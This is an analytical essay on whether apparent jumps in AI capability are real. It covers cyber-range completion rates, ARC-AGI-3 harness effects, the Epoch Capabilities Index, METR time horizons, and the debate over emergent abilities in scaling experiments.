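| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the steps | 50% | 69% | about 69% |
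| Furthest point in ten attempts | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of attempts completed | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| At least one completion in ten | no | yes | yes |

(The 30% for GPT-5.5 comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Point Estimate gives two completions instead of three.)

Over ten runs, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, but Point Estimate judges its average across those runs to be only slightly ahead of the earlier trend. The phrase "the first model to finish" suggests that it crossed a barrier, although Opus 4.6 had been four steps short of the end in its best attempt.

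The published figures also imply that the two Anthropic models' results overlap. Mythos Preview's ten attempts add up to 220 steps. The three completed runs account for 96 of them, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, fewer than Opus 4.6 reached in its best attempt.

We can put a ceiling on d without seeing the individual runs. The SD of Mythos Preview's results is smallest, at 6.9 steps, if all seven unfinished attempts stopped at the same point. By the same reasoning, the SD for Opus 4.6 is at least 4.2 steps. If we treat AISI's rounded averages as exact, the lead is 6 steps, so d can't be more than about 1 and the lead can't be more than about 2.3 SE. A d of about 1 is a substantial improvement, but it is far from a gap and too small to separate the two models by the taxonomists' cut-off of 2.56.

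Counts of completions are even less certain. If two models had the same chance of finishing and completed three of 20 attempts between them, all three completions would come from the same model about 21% of the time. The Wilson interval is 0% to 28% for 0 completions in 10 attempts, and 11% to 60% for 3 in 10. Opus 4.6 may therefore have been able to complete the attack occasionally, even though it didn't in its ten attempts.

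The name "Mythos Preview" covers more than one model. According to Epoch AI, an early internal checkpoint (a saved version from training) was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. Chance could explain that increase, since two equally good models would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

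In all these results, each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). AISI found that models were still making progress when they reached that limit, so some unfinished attempts might have been completed with a larger budget. On its separate suite of shorter tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six longest tasks under that cap but solved it every time without the cap.

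### ARC-AGI-3 on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games. Players must discover the rules and the goal without instructions, and they are scored on both completing levels and using few actions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was Claude Opus 4.6's 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. In July, the foundation verified a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%.

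On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores come from different harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations to fit the context window.

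| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effort setting changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, a little reasoning gives a worse result than none. The advertised 99.9% is the best of six results that average 98.3%, so part of the 1.6-point difference may be luck.

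The harness had already affected the previous model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled in July when the company retained the model's reasoning and turned on conversation condensing. The model itself was unchanged, so a chart of both scores by date would show a jump even though no new system had been introduced.

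TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, a technology news site, had made the same comparison. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and Astra's came from the Provider Adapter. Astra led by 55 points on the Standard harness, and the Provider Adapter added another 37, for a total gap of 92. If Sol's threefold gain applied to the 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23% with similar help, and Astra would have led by about 76 points.

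Astra's lead over Sol is very large on either harness, so the mistake exaggerated a real jump. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, and the Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer with access to OpenAI's features would get. A claim about a jump should compare both models' scores on the same harness.

### Average, best and panel

People often judge a jump by whether the new system has overtaken humans, but a benchmark can have several human scores. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which a player infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested more than 400 people on the benchmark when it announced it in March 2025. The average participant solved about 60% of the tasks they tried. The foundation also credited a human panel with 100%, because every task had been solved by at least two people within two attempts,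 a condition the benchmark was designed to meet.

The best individual's score is a third bar, between the average and the panel's score. These bars would be far apart even if everyone were equally good. Suppose that 400 people each try 100 tasks, with a 60% chance of solving any given task. The average score is 60%, and the best person will score around 75% by luck alone. If nine such people try each task, at least two will solve it 99.6% of the time. Real people differ in ability, which raises the best score further.

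A system that goes from 55% to 80% on such a test has therefore overtaken the average person and possibly the best one, but is still well below the panel. People can support or dispute a claim that the result is superhuman by choosing which human score to cite. The panel's score is a poor match for a model's score on a single attempt, and the average person's is a better one, because the panel's score resembles pass@k, with different people in place of repeated attempts.

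ARC-AGI-3 has a different human baseline. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. This excludes people who failed, so the baseline is harder to match than the median participant's performance. If 40 out of 100 players complete a level, a model that matches the median of those 40 has done better than about 80 of the 100. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of the levels. However, the human participants had no scratch pad, while even the Standard harness lets a model carry written notes from one turn to the next.

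## How the scale of a benchmark creates or hides a jump

A benchmark score can jump while the ability behind it rises steadily, even if testers keep the harness fixed and repeat every item until luck no longer matters. Suppose a system solves every item whose difficulty is below its ability and none above it. As its ability grows, its score rises quickly through levels of difficulty where the benchmark has many items and barely moves where it has few.

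### How item difficulty shapes a score

Researchers often describe this relationship with the logistic function,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 at x = 0. The table follows five invented systems, each 2 units more able than the last, on three benchmarks. On the "spread" benchmark, a system of ability x scores σ(x). The "bunched" benchmark packs its items twice as tightly around 0, which makes the score σ(2x). The "split" benchmark has half its items packed around −3 and the other half around 3, as tightly as on the bunched one.

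| Ability | Spread | Bunched | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 0.03% | 6% |
| −2 | 12% | 2% | 44% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 56% |
| 4 | 98% | 99.97% | 94% |

On the bunched benchmark, the two middle steps account for 96 of the 100 points, so a chart would look flat, rise suddenly and then look flat again. Scores on the split benchmark jump, level off and jump again. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that progress had stalled at 50% and then resumed, although ability rose by the same amount at every step.

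If the logistic form is right, converting scores to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), removes the distortion. On the spread benchmark, a rise from 50% to 60% corresponds to 0.4 units of ability, while a rise from 89% to 99% corresponds to 2.5 units, about six times as much.

No conversion works at 0% or 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable. A floor like this hides progress until a system solves its first items, which can then look like a jump from nothing. A ceiling hides everything that happens after a system has solved them all. The actual limits may not be 0% and 100%. Guessing gives about 25% on questions with four options, and wrong answer keys can keep even a perfect system below 100%.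 (Strict marking of long answers can also make progress look sudden, as some scaling experiments show.)

Error bars on scores can be misleading near a ceiling. With 100 items, the SE of a score falls from 5 points at 50% to 1.4 points at 98%. Over the same range, the SE of the ability estimate on the spread benchmark rises from 0.2 to 0.7 units, because the curve of score against ability is so flat near the ceiling that a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in ability.

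### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to avoid floors and ceilings by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues developed the method behind it, which resembles the *item response theory* that exam designers use. It assumes that

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A large α means that the benchmark's items are close together in difficulty, so scores rise steeply over a narrow range of capability.

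Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose a model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, both with a slope of 1. The model is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 3 units apart. If a newer model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, it is 1 unit above that benchmark and therefore 2 units better than the older model. Even without being tested on the easy benchmark, it can be expected to score about 98% there. The same 2-unit improvement is a gain of 46 points on the hard benchmark and about 10 on the easy one.

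The real calculation does this for all models and benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with three or fewer scores. The calculation starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values.

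The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or units. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published ECI uses the same approach with different units, which put GPT-5 at 150.

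Capability estimates for the newest models are imprecise when few benchmarks are hard enough to challenge them. With a slope of 1, raising a score from 98% to 99.5% moves a model from 3.9 to 5.3 units above the benchmark's difficulty, an increase of 1.4 units. Near 50%, the same 1.5-point gain adds only 0.06 units. A few faulty items or lucky answers can therefore change a top model's estimate substantially unless it has also been tested on harder benchmarks. When nearly all models fail a new benchmark, its difficulty is also uncertain, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it.

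A single number also leaves out what each model is good at. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Adding programming benchmarks would therefore raise Claude's capability estimate even if the models stayed the same. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, because the method treats each benchmark as one result, however many items it has.

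### From 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath

The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, was about 5% when Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. The ECI frontier rose much more evenly over roughly the same period, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch gives for the period since September 2024.

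The ECI formula shows how both can be true. A logistic curve that passes through 5% at an ECI of 150 and 97.6% at an ECI of 167 gives these scores for four equal steps:

| ECI | Score on the curve |
|---|---|
| 150 | 5% |
| 154 | 22% |
| 158.5 | 59% |
| 163 | 89% |
| 167 | 97.6% |

A steady rise in the ECI is therefore compatible with a 38-point gain in one step and a 9-point gain in another. The curve doesn't prove that this happened, because a curve can be drawn through any two rising scores. The ECI and FrontierMath also aren't independent measures, since Epoch includes FrontierMath in the index.

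The problems changed as well. The 5% score was on the original set of 50, and the 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 that Epoch released in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Correcting a wrong answer key raises the highest possible score. If a fifth of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty, for example, a system that solved every problem correctly would have scored only 80%. The correction can't explain most of the increase, though, because the earliest models also failed on nearly all the sound problems.

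The jump from almost none to almost all is the result that matters to someone who wants to know whether AI can solve problems of this kind, but it is weak evidence that general capability broke from its trend. Tier 4 is also now useless for detecting the next jump, because even a far better successor to Astra could add only 2.4 points. Epoch acknowledged this by declaring the benchmark saturated.

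### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, scores them in hours and minutes instead of percentages. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time human experts need, not the time the model takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the experts are mostly contractors with about five years' experience, and the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

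METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

chance of success on a task of length t = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β) (METR 2026, technical note). On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which gives a β of about 0.58. The next table compares that curve with an invented system that has the same 50% horizon but a curve twice as steep.

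| Task length | Claude Opus 4.5 | Steeper system |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour 28 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 13% |

If one of these systems replaced the other, the 50% horizon would not change, while the 80% horizon would more than triple or fall by more than two thirds.

The choice of success rate also changes how large a real improvement looks. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.5, but the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only about 1.4, according to figures in Lewis (2026, *General capability*). Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% success gives a horizon of about 7 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

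A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success can vary widely among tasks of that length. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This puts it between a system that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, and one that has an even chance on every task.

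### How the tasks move the horizon

A time horizon has natural units, but it still depends on which tasks are in the suite. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the original suite and 1.5 times on the new one, so the step between them shrank by half a doubling although neither model had changed.

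A comparison may depend on only a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range in the data behind METR's measurements, and that range mattered most for frontier models in 2025. A developer who happened to train on a few similar problems could have raised its model's time horizon considerably.

The shape of the fitted curve can also make a model appear less capable when it becomes more reliable on short tasks. Lewis reports that crediting Opus 4.6 with success on all the short tasks it failed lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%. Failures on short tasks flatten the curve, so it declines more slowly on long tasks too. Removing those failures steepens the curve, which then crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

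Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that correcting for them might lower frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though it can't rule out a drop of as little as 0% or as much as 60% in the 50% horizons.

Uncertainty grows rapidly as models begin to solve the hardest tasks in the suite. METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to set an upper limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A lead of several hours above that level is therefore not evidence of a jump.

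METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Comparing a work week with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 would mix two sets of tasks. The changes in January are a good reason not to treat the whole difference as progress.

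The update also included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Like a zero on FrontierMath, this result is a floor. It shows that the models fell short, but not whether the next model will still fall far short or just succeed. Horizons also vary with the kind of work, and METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

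Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving series of models would appear to leap across the range from 2 to 30 minutes.

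### Can one step be twice as large as another?

Lewis argues that no existing measure of general AI capability can support claims about the size of a step. Such claims need an *interval scale*, on which each unit represents the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Benchmark scores usually put models in roughly the right order, but they may stretch some differences and compress others.

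On METR's revised figures, Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it is 1.3 doublings, about a seventh of the number between GPT-3.5's 30 seconds and Opus 4.5. Lewis finds the comparison in minutes absurd. He suspects that the time humans need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case an exponential rise in time horizons would be a steady rise in ability, though he doesn't claim that doublings are the true unit.

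The distances between ECI scores depend largely on the assumed logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and Lewis notes that it fitted the scores equally well. A rise from 88% to 98% represents more capability than one from 50% to 70% on the logistic curve, but half as much on the straight line. The available scores aren't enough to tell which is right.

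On Ho and colleagues' scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is also about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people were less impressed by it. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step seem smaller, or that sparse data made the estimates for early models unreliable. Lewis replies that the method never guaranteed units that match impressiveness. The same doubt applies to claims about rates, such as METR's estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), that Anthropic's version of the index has been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

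Lewis is more worried that benchmark developers choose items that separate the models of the day, so the scale changes along with what it measures. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many of them test multi-step reasoning, which newer models are especially good at. Lewis thinks this could explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

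Some claims about jumps do not depend on how the scale is spaced. Stretching or compressing a scale without changing the order of the results does not change the overlap between two distributions, or the chance that a random result from the newer system beats one from the older system. If no results lie between two groups, none will lie there after the change. However, the standardised difference d can change, and so can the slope of a trend. For example, a trend that is a straight line when plotted in doublings is an accelerating curve when plotted in minutes.

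The objection is also weaker for the broad pattern than for individual steps. Lewis accepts that the overall ECI picture would be much the same under different plausible curves. He also accepts that people can sometimes tell that one difference is larger than another without exact units, but not that they can say precisely how much larger.

Defenders of these scales can reply that a unit is meaningful if it predicts other results. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known time horizons to fit a relation between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, then tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation (an R² of 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. On their scale, a gain of 0.19 units predicts a doubling of the time horizon wherever a model starts, so a step twice as large predicts twice as many doublings,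 which can be tested. Similarly, Fithian's revised horizons predict results left out of the calculation better than METR's do.

This is a good reply, but predicting one set of tests from another is easier than predicting useful work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares horizons estimated from the ECI with data that Google and OpenAI published on their own internal tasks. Models succeeded 80% of the time on internal tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The ECI-based estimates were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

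Part of the discrepancy arises because METR's task times come from contractors who don't know the projects. Someone who does may finish the same task up to ten times faster. A constant factor of 33 wouldn't change the pace of progress, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the rule that 5 ECI points double the 80% horizon will hold for METR's tasks but not for research at OpenAI, so a jump on the index will be a poor guide to how much more work OpenAI's models can do inside the company.

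## Sudden abilities in scaling experiments

The ECI and METR's time horizons mostly compare released models. In a scaling experiment, researchers instead train models of several sizes with much the same recipe and plot performance against size. A model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text, falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on some tasks stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rise sharply.

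### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of sudden abilities. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

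A model's failure at a task did not reliably predict that a larger model would fail too. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of word meanings called Word in Context, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the design change they had suggested.

Wei and colleagues thought that the model size at which an ability appears could vary. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. They also suspected that strict scoring made improvement look sudden in some cases. On six tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving at sizes where the scores were flat. But they considered strict scoring an incomplete explanation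 at best, because they saw the same pattern on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing marking

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric was the main cause of the sudden jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If each token independently has the same probability p of being right, the whole answer is right with probability p^10.

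| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

For ten-token answers, raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% removes three errors per answer on average but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 90% to 99% removes less than one error and adds more than 55 points. A chart of exact-match scores therefore looks flat and then steep, although the number of wrong tokens falls throughout.

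Small tests exaggerate the effect. At 50% accuracy per token, about one answer in a thousand is fully correct, so a 100-item test will give a score of exactly zero about nine times out of ten. Gaps between the available model sizes also exaggerate it. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to four GPT-3 models, none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Even a gradual rise over that 26-fold range would look like a single step.

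The argument also applies to multiple-choice questions, where a model scores 1 if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other, and 0 otherwise. If the correct option's probability rises from 5% to 30% while a wrong option stays at 31%, the score remains 0. A further rise to 32% changes it to 1. The Brier score, which is based on the squared errors in the probabilities, improves throughout.

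Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores on the longer answers jumped as the models grew, but token errors in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test items, even the smallest model scored above chance. LaMDA's gains on multiple-choice tasks no longer looked sudden under the Brier score. The researchers also produced jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly with network size. When they counted only the images reconstructed to within a chosen error, an ability seemed to appear suddenly.

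They also examined Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of them appeared under exact match or multiple-choice marking. This figure describes the metrics under which people had claimed abilities, not how many abilities vanished when someone changed the metric. So Zhao and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they describe the other 8% as abilities that remain emergent.

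Some apparent jumps would also turn up by chance, because BIG-Bench's roughly 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give about 88,000 combinations to check.

"Mirage" is a fair word for some of these jumps in the sense that they were predictable, because a forecaster who tracked token errors would have had plenty of warning. But the word doesn't fit the change in usefulness. A long sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a model that gets 90% of its sums right is useful in a way that a model that gets 0.1% right is not. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and they say explicitly that language models may have real emergent abilities.

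The size of the effect depends on the assumption that token errors are independent. If a model's errors tend to occur in the same answers, the exact-match curve is less steep. If the tokens of each answer are either all right or all wrong, the exact-match score equals the per-token accuracy, so there is no distortion.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some later results don't fit the metric explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, as models trained. All three began to improve markedly only once the loss on general text had fallen below a certain level, so the tipping point remained even with continuous metrics. However, this kind of tipping point is a change of slope, which doesn't require a leap between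 one model and the next.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that performance on tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation stays discontinuous regardless of the metric.

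The survey also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen for jumps. The formula divides the range of the scores by the square root of the median squared step. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the result is 85/10 = 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence, even though the last model gained 70 points. The formula is good at detecting a jump that follows flat scores, but it can miss one that follows modest gains.

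### One run per size, or hundreds

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the dispute over sudden abilities as one between Wei and Schaeffer. Both sides mostly relied on one training run per model size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained 250 models at each size on counting and 200 on addition, changing only the random seed.

Suppose that every training run either succeeds and scores 80% or fails and scores 0%, and that larger models succeed more often.

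| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 0% and 80% equally |
| 4 | 70% | 56% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 72% | 80% |

The mean rises by 16 points at every step, although no model scores near 40%. The most common score, the *mode*, changes only once, midway through the steps.

A researcher who trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing the results leap once from 0% to 80% and stay there. The leap is most likely to come just before or just after size 3, but 30% of such leaps come at the first or last step. There is also a 41% chance that the results will fall back to 0% at least once after a success. Two laboratories using the same recipe could easily report different "critical sizes" without either making a mistake.

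Zhao and colleagues found this kind of variety in their counting models. One seed's series of runs showed a dramatic jump across model sizes, while another's was close to a straight line. Sharing a seed doesn't make models of different sizes meaningfully related, so each series was effectively one random draw per size.

The tasks tested whether a model had learned a method that works beyond its training examples. In the counting task, a model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes out the sequence from the first to the second. The models trained on sequences of length up to 30 and were tested on sequences of length 60. For addition, they trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. They wrote their sums backwards and had hints that marked the position of each digit, both of which make the method easier to learn.

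On addition, Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it scored above 20%. Both the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually around the model size where the mode jumped from failure to success. The change was sudden only between two and three layers.

To locate that change, they used the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If both sets have the same number of runs, one can sort each set from worst to best, pair the runs in order and take the square root of the average squared difference in score. Suppose nine of ten large models score 80% and one scores 0%, while three of ten smaller models score 80% and seven score 0%. Six of the ten pairs differ by 80 points, so the distance is 80 × √0.6, or about 62 points.

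Zhao and colleagues measured how far each model size's distribution was from that of the largest size. This distance dropped sharply when models with eight attention heads per layer reached three layers, and when models with six layers reached two heads per layer. Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. The researchers interpret these points, where the successful cluster first appears, as the minimum capacity for the task. The distribution was changing slowly by the time its mode jumped.

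Missing capacity was particularly clear in counting. Single-layer models were nearly perfect on sequences as long as those in training, but all failed at length 60, however wide the layer was.

The chance of success doesn't always rise with model size. When Zhao and colleagues widened their four-layer counting models, the mean score fell before it recovered. The mean among successful runs, here those scoring above 50%, rose throughout, so the overall mean fell because a smaller share of runs learned to count. A reader who saw only the overall mean could mistake this for a decline in how well the successful models counted.

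### Clusters in the loss

Exact-match marking could have produced these clusters, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure. They took the highest loss on any single token in each answer and averaged these values over the test. They used the highest loss because one wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong, and averaging over 40 digits would hide the error. The addition runs still formed two clusters. The counting runs did too at some sizes, though the failures were more spread out.

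They then turned to real language models. To avoid training one hundreds of times from scratch, they took the Qwen2.5 models, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They continued training on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions, with 80 different random replacements per mixture. (An appendix gives 20 for the mixtures with the larger model.)

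| Parameters | Share of MMLU in the training data | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | most runs near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | over 20% | all runs around 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | all runs around 25% or more |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a model near 0% is failing to give valid answers. The gap in the second row therefore mostly reflects whether a model has learned to answer in the required format. It provides very little evidence of a sudden gain in knowledge of law or history.

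The clusters remained when performance was measured by loss instead of accuracy. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model with 10% MMLU data, Hartigan and Hartigan's dip test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak (p < 0.001). With 5% MMLU data, models that all had near-zero accuracy formed separate groups by loss. The loss on the training text had one smooth peak across 80 runs, so the clusters weren't just ordinary training noise.

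Scores separated most widely in a grammar experiment where models learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The dog who can't bark can swim," the first rule correctly gives "Can the dog who can't bark swim?" and the second gives "Can't the dog who bark can swim?" On such sentences, the scores of three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each applied one of the rules consistently.

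This experiment also shows that the mean, and therefore the odds of success, can change suddenly. Mean accuracy jumped from near 0% to 80% once the share of training sentences that favour the correct rule reached 10%.

Zhao and colleagues show that the size at which a single run succeeds can be well above the minimum size needed, since some smaller models trained with the same recipe would also have succeeded. They present this as a correction to the view that an ability unlocks at a particular size. They also show that individual models can still fall into separate clusters under a continuous loss, which they present as a correction to the view that better metrics turn jumps into smooth curves. Smooth averages may let a forecaster predict the odds of success but not what the next model will do.

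Both papers were more cautious than the camps that formed around them. Wei and colleagues denied that thresholds were fixed, and Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for real jumps. The random-seed experiments are consistent with both caveats, but they don't show how many of the abilities on Wei's list had bimodal scores across seeds, because nobody has retrained those models.

### Other repeated training runs

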